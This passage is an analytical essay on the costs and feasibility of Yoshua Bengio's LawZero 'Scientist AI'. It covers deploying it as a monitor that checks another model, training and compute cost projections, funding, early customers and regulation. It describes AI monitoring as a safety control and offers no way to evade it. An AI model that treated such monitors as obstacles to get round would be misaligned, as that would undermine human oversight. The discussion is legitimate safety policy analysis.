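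Some companies already pay to run a second full-sized model to monitor the first. Replacing that monitor with a Scientist AI of similar size might not cost much more per check if it answered in a single pass. The main new expense would be training the Scientist AI, because a company that uses the same model as both agent and monitor doesn't have to train a separate monitor.

A company could try fine-tuning an existing model without committing to the approach. The resulting model would lack the mathematical guarantee, so the case for it would rest on tests, as it does for other models. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that he wants a plan that will have produced something useful whenever time runs out, so he would start with quick versions that don't meet all the conditions of the theorem and strengthen them if there is time. He thought a fine-tuned guardrail could come soon, but the full agent might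 take "more years than months".

That wait makes full replacement much more expensive. If a leading training run costs $2 billion today and costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, matching the leaders two years from now will cost about $25 billion. A developer whose budget doesn't grow falls behind even if its method has no overhead, because cheaper chips increase its computation only 1.49-fold a year, while its rivals' computation grows fivefold.

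By spring 2026, LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy. Canada has since promised C$150 million and Germany €100 million, a total of C$300 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec. Pomaga jeden z ojców chrzestnych AI*. LawZero plans to spend the government money on researchers, an office in Berlin and its own computing infrastructure in Canada. Epoch AI puts the world's capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year. At that rate, the industry spends $35 million in 18 minutes and C$300 million in about two hours. Most of that spending isn't for training new models, so the comparison exaggerates the gap. But Bengio himself estimates that a full-scale model would cost billions, which is several times what LawZero has.

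LawZero would therefore need richer backers, and companies may be hard to persuade. Bengio accepts that taking risks is rational for each company while competition continues, since one that held back a dangerous model could become irrelevant. He believes most would choose a method that was both safe and capable, though Wiblin added that this would depend on the cost.

The first customers might be those that most need reliability. Wiblin suggested banks and armed forces, and Bengio agreed that they would probably get early versions. A bank that doesn't trust today's agents enough to use them loses little by choosing one that is five months behind.

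Developers could also spend the same money improving current safety methods. In Wiblin's example of how many safety researchers reason, fixing the worst problems in today's systems cuts the risk of disaster from 50 to 10 percent, which is four times as valuable as a better method that cuts it from 10 percent to zero. Bengio replied that the two efforts aren't mutually exclusive, and that his would cost a fraction of what companies spend now. This is a good answer for a small trial or an inexpensive guardrail, but it is less convincing for a full replacement, which would compete with existing models for the same chips and engineers.

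Regulation could reduce the competitive disadvantage. Bengio expects governments to be more willing to require safe designs once someone shows that a safe system can also be capable. If every developer had to use a method with an overhead factor of 10, none would fall 17 months behind the others. But countries with such a rule could still fall behind countries without one. Amodei similarly says that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restricting sales of advanced chips to China. If those restrictions lengthened the American lead, American developers could accept a larger overhead before a Chinese rival caught up.
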